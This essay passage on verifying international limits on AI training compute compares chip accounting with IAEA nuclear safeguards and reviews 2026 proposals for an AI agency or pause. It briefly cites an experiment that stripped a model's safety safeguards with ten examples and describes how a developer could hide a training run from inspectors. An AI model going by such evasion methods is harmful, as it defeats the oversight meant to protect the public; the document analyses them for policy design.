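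Better algorithms are a more certain problem. Ho and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ in 2028, which today's chips could perform in 90 days at 14 megawatts. Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but would then have to inspect universities and hospitals as well as the largest companies. Monitoring can give governments some time, since the newest abilities usually appear first in the largest runs, but it can't keep an ability rare for long.

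Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Ansari describes how a company could train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the legal threshold. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Removing its safeguards takes almost none, and Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did so with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Companies also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which uses compute every time someone asks it a question.

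These developments matter less if governments limit the number of chips instead of the size of each training run. Chips used to answer questions could also train models, so a limit on the total number would cover both uses. But it would restrict ordinary business as well as dangerous research, and companies would fight it much harder.

### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA has tracked nuclear material for more than half a century. More than 180 states have agreements under which they declare their material, and inspectors check the records, weigh and measure samples, and install cameras and seals. The agency measures possible losses in "significant quantities", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their visits to detect a loss in time, within about a month for material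 that could go straight into a weapon.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error there would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Counting chips involves no such measurement error, so a shortfall would mean that chips were missing.

A significant quantity of compute would be much harder to set than one of plutonium. For the 10²⁷ run, it would be about 162,000 H100-equivalents if inspectors came every 90 days. If they came every 30 days, a cheater would need three times as many chips to finish between visits. The cheater could instead save the partly trained model, clear the machines before inspectors arrived and continue after they left. The inspectors would then find nothing, whereas stolen plutonium would still be missing when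 they arrived. Inspectors would also have to cut the quantity tenfold every two years to keep up with improvements in algorithms, while the IAEA's quantity for plutonium has been 8 kilograms since the 1970s.

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA's members approved a stronger type of agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states now apply. These states declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors swab walls and equipment because uranium particles can show years later what a country did there. They would find no such traces of an AI training run, but the notice period and the rules that let a host shield commercial secrets during a visit would suit AI.

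The IAEA inspects some 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations with a few hundred inspectors and around 160 million euros a year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs 38 billion dollars to build, so the IAEA's annual inspection budget is about half a percent of that. Money would not be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate, though governments would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand the chips.

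### When a country breaks the rules

Once the IAEA finds a breach, sanctions depend on the Security Council. North Korea's case shows how long this can take. In 1992 the government told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

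The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council then imposed broad sanctions, thirteen years after the first report. North Korea has tested five more bombs since. IAEA inspectors returned briefly but left in 2009, and the agency has since had to rely largely on satellite images.

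Inspectors in North Korea detected a lie from a few samples, and governments knew about it a decade before the first nuclear test, but states disagreed about what to do. Colossus 2 could finish the 10²⁷ training run in 13 days, so by the time an AI inspectorate took its findings to the Security Council, the model's makers might already have copied it to other computers.

Iran received more attention and a quicker response. An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring, even of the workshops that made its centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran then exceeded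 the limits and cut back the inspectors' access. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in breach, Israel attacked its nuclear sites. The United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and in November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months. American and Iranian forces fought again in 2026. Monitoring had been good enough to establish how much uranium Iran had, but Israel and the United States chose military action over further diplomacy, and inspectors knew much less afterwards.

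The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement contained one useful idea for AI, a reversed veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the procedure restored the sanctions legally but did not settle the political dispute. Governments could write a similar clause into an AI agreement, perhaps with a deadline of days instead of weeks, though the United States and China would each have to accept that it could be used against them.

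*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power deters the others from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage their data centres. Better monitoring could make such a standoff safer, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack on a rumour. It would also help each side target its sabotage more accurately.

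### A sensor network without a treaty

Governments have built one large monitoring system for a treaty that is not yet in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

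The treaty's signatories nevertheless set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built about 300 of 337 planned stations and laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency waves in the air, and sample the air for radioactive gas. The commission spends around 130 million dollars a year and sends the data to signatory states. Its stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The United States and China both host stations and help to pay for the network, although neither has ratified the treaty.

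The commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty takes effect, and it leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This limited role probably helped it survive. The stations can keep running without anyone making an accusation, and their data also help with tsunami warnings.

An AI training run produces no shock wave that a station in another country could record, so a network for monitoring data centres would depend on satellite images, trade records and electricity data. Governments could start a shared centre to collect these before agreeing on any limit on computing power. When they later discussed a limit, they would have years of data and an experienced staff. Epoch AI has shown that a private research group can do much of this work.

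### Whether the IAEA could take on AI

The objectives in the IAEA's 1956 statute concern atomic energy. Article III lets the agency apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" when the parties ask. Read alone, those words could include a deal on AI chips. But the rest of the statute is about nuclear material and activities, so members who opposed an AI role could easily argue that the agency had exceeded its mandate.

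Members could amend the statute. Under Article XVIII, this takes a two-thirds vote at the agency's General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members. That is about 120 governments, many of which need their parliaments' approval. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but more than 25 years later too few members have accepted it for it to take effect.

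An AI role could also harm the IAEA's nuclear work. Governments that now let inspectors into reactors might become more cautious if the same organisation also wanted to see their data centres. Disputes over AI would also come before its Board, which is already divided over Iran. The IAEA could more safely train other inspectors, advise on seals and record-keeping, and explain how it protects commercial secrets, none of which would require amending its statute.

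### Proposals for a new agency

In one of the most detailed plans, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would promote research and share benefits while checking that countries regulate frontier AI properly. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes in stages, first testing models, then developing safeguards, then monitoring compliance, and finally trying out inspections of data centres. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would do for chips what the NPT does for nuclear weapons. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. Governments would begin with serial numbers and a register, then add random audits, and eventually features built into the chips.

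The plan's main strength is that countries would lose something by staying out. As with the bank and money-laundering rules, the penalty would not depend on the Security Council. The penalty would work best on countries that import all their chips. It would not work on the United States, whose companies design most chips, and it would have less and less effect on China, where Huawei already fills data centres such as Horinger with its own chips. China might be more interested in joining if certification gave it access to American chips. But the United States would then have to sell China the hardware it has been trying to withhold, and it tightened its restrictions on those sales again in November 2026.

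The network of institutes has also moved away from the role Belfield proposed for it. Since he wrote in 2024, its members have narrowed their mandate to the science of measurement, and the United States has opposed new international bodies for AI. Belfield warns that the work may take years or decades, and that the case for it weakens if developers find ways to train frontier models without huge data centres.

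In June 2026, two of the companies such an agency would inspect called for stronger international coordination. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors. The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It asked for systems that let developers check one another, rather than for an agency, and acknowledged that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also said that any pause would require decisions about what triggers it, what ends it and who judges.

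OpenAI went further four days later, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) repeated the company's old call for an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk in *Built for broad benefit*. They said one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give AI technology to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). OpenAI has since promised to support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

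Critics questioned the proposal's timing and doubted it would succeed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, days before making the proposal. A pause could benefit a company that is already ahead. This is a reason for close examination, but the proposal would bind Anthropic too, and a verification system would work the same way whatever its sponsor's motives.

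*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) is a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Goldstein takes the danger seriously but expects efforts to pause AI development to face extraordinary barriers. Verification systems for nuclear weapons took decades to build, and there may not be that much time for AI. Nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain. Goldstein's main criticism is that Anthropic's plan never mentions China, whose participation a worldwide pause would require.

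History supports the last point. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. According to studies that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The NPT succeeded two decades later, after both powers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Chinese leaders could see Altman's forum, led by the United States and offering technology in return for obedience, much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

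Hatz also explains why the comparison is useful even though AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways. AI negotiators can learn what to avoid from failed nuclear policies and point to bold ones to make ambitious ideas respectable. The most relevant lesson for AI is that rivals accept inspection when they fear the same thing. The United States and China still seem to fear falling behind each other more than they fear rogue AI systems.

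### Steps an existing body could take

Governments could start by sharing voluntary statistics on computing power. Since the early 2000s, countries including the United States and China have sent monthly figures on oil production and stocks to a shared database, the Joint Organisations Data Initiative. In 2011, after a jump in food prices, the G20 set up a similar system for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which the UN's food agency hosts. The figures are imperfect. In 2018, for example, China raised its estimates of a decade of maize harvests by a total of more than 250 million tonnes. But traders and governments still prefer the figures to guesswork, and countries did not have to accept inspectors to produce them.

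Each country could report once a year how many data centres it has above 50 megawatts, their total power and the approximate number of AI chips. The ITU already collects telecommunication statistics from nearly every government, including those of the United States and China. The International Energy Agency, a body linked to the OECD that studies electricity use by data centres, has more relevant expertise but fewer members. The EU could contribute quickly because it already requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use. In September 2026, G20 ministers agreed to voluntarily share non-sensitive data on production capacity, so the United States could present the reporting as an extension of a policy it has already accepted.

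A government could leave out its secret sites, and nobody could force it to correct the figures, but outside analysts could compare its total with their own estimates. They would probably notice if half of a country's capacity were missing, but they would not notice an omission the size of a single 10²⁷ run. The statistics would therefore help people follow trends and spot gross dishonesty, but they could not be used to enforce a limit.

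Governments would also have to count computing power in the same way. A GB300 chip counts as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second or double that, depending on the number format, so two governments could honestly report totals for the same hardware that differ by a factor of two. ISO/IEC could settle this in a vocabulary standard, the type its members find easiest to agree on.

The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, analyses images of floods and war damage for other agencies. With donors' money, it could publish a yearly map of the largest data centres, giving countries without their own satellites the same basic information as the United States and China. It could begin with sites that companies have announced, so as not to start by accusing a government of hiding something.

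Two willing governments could also practise an inspection without signing a treaty. From 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, rehearsed how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. They used mock weapons and designed equipment that would show only yes or no. Britain and Norway could hold a similar rehearsal in a data centre, and the British AI Security Institute has the technical staff to help. Inspectors would count the chips, check a sample of serial numbers and try to find a training run that the hosts had hidden. If they failed, they would learn which of Ansari's missing tools they needed most.
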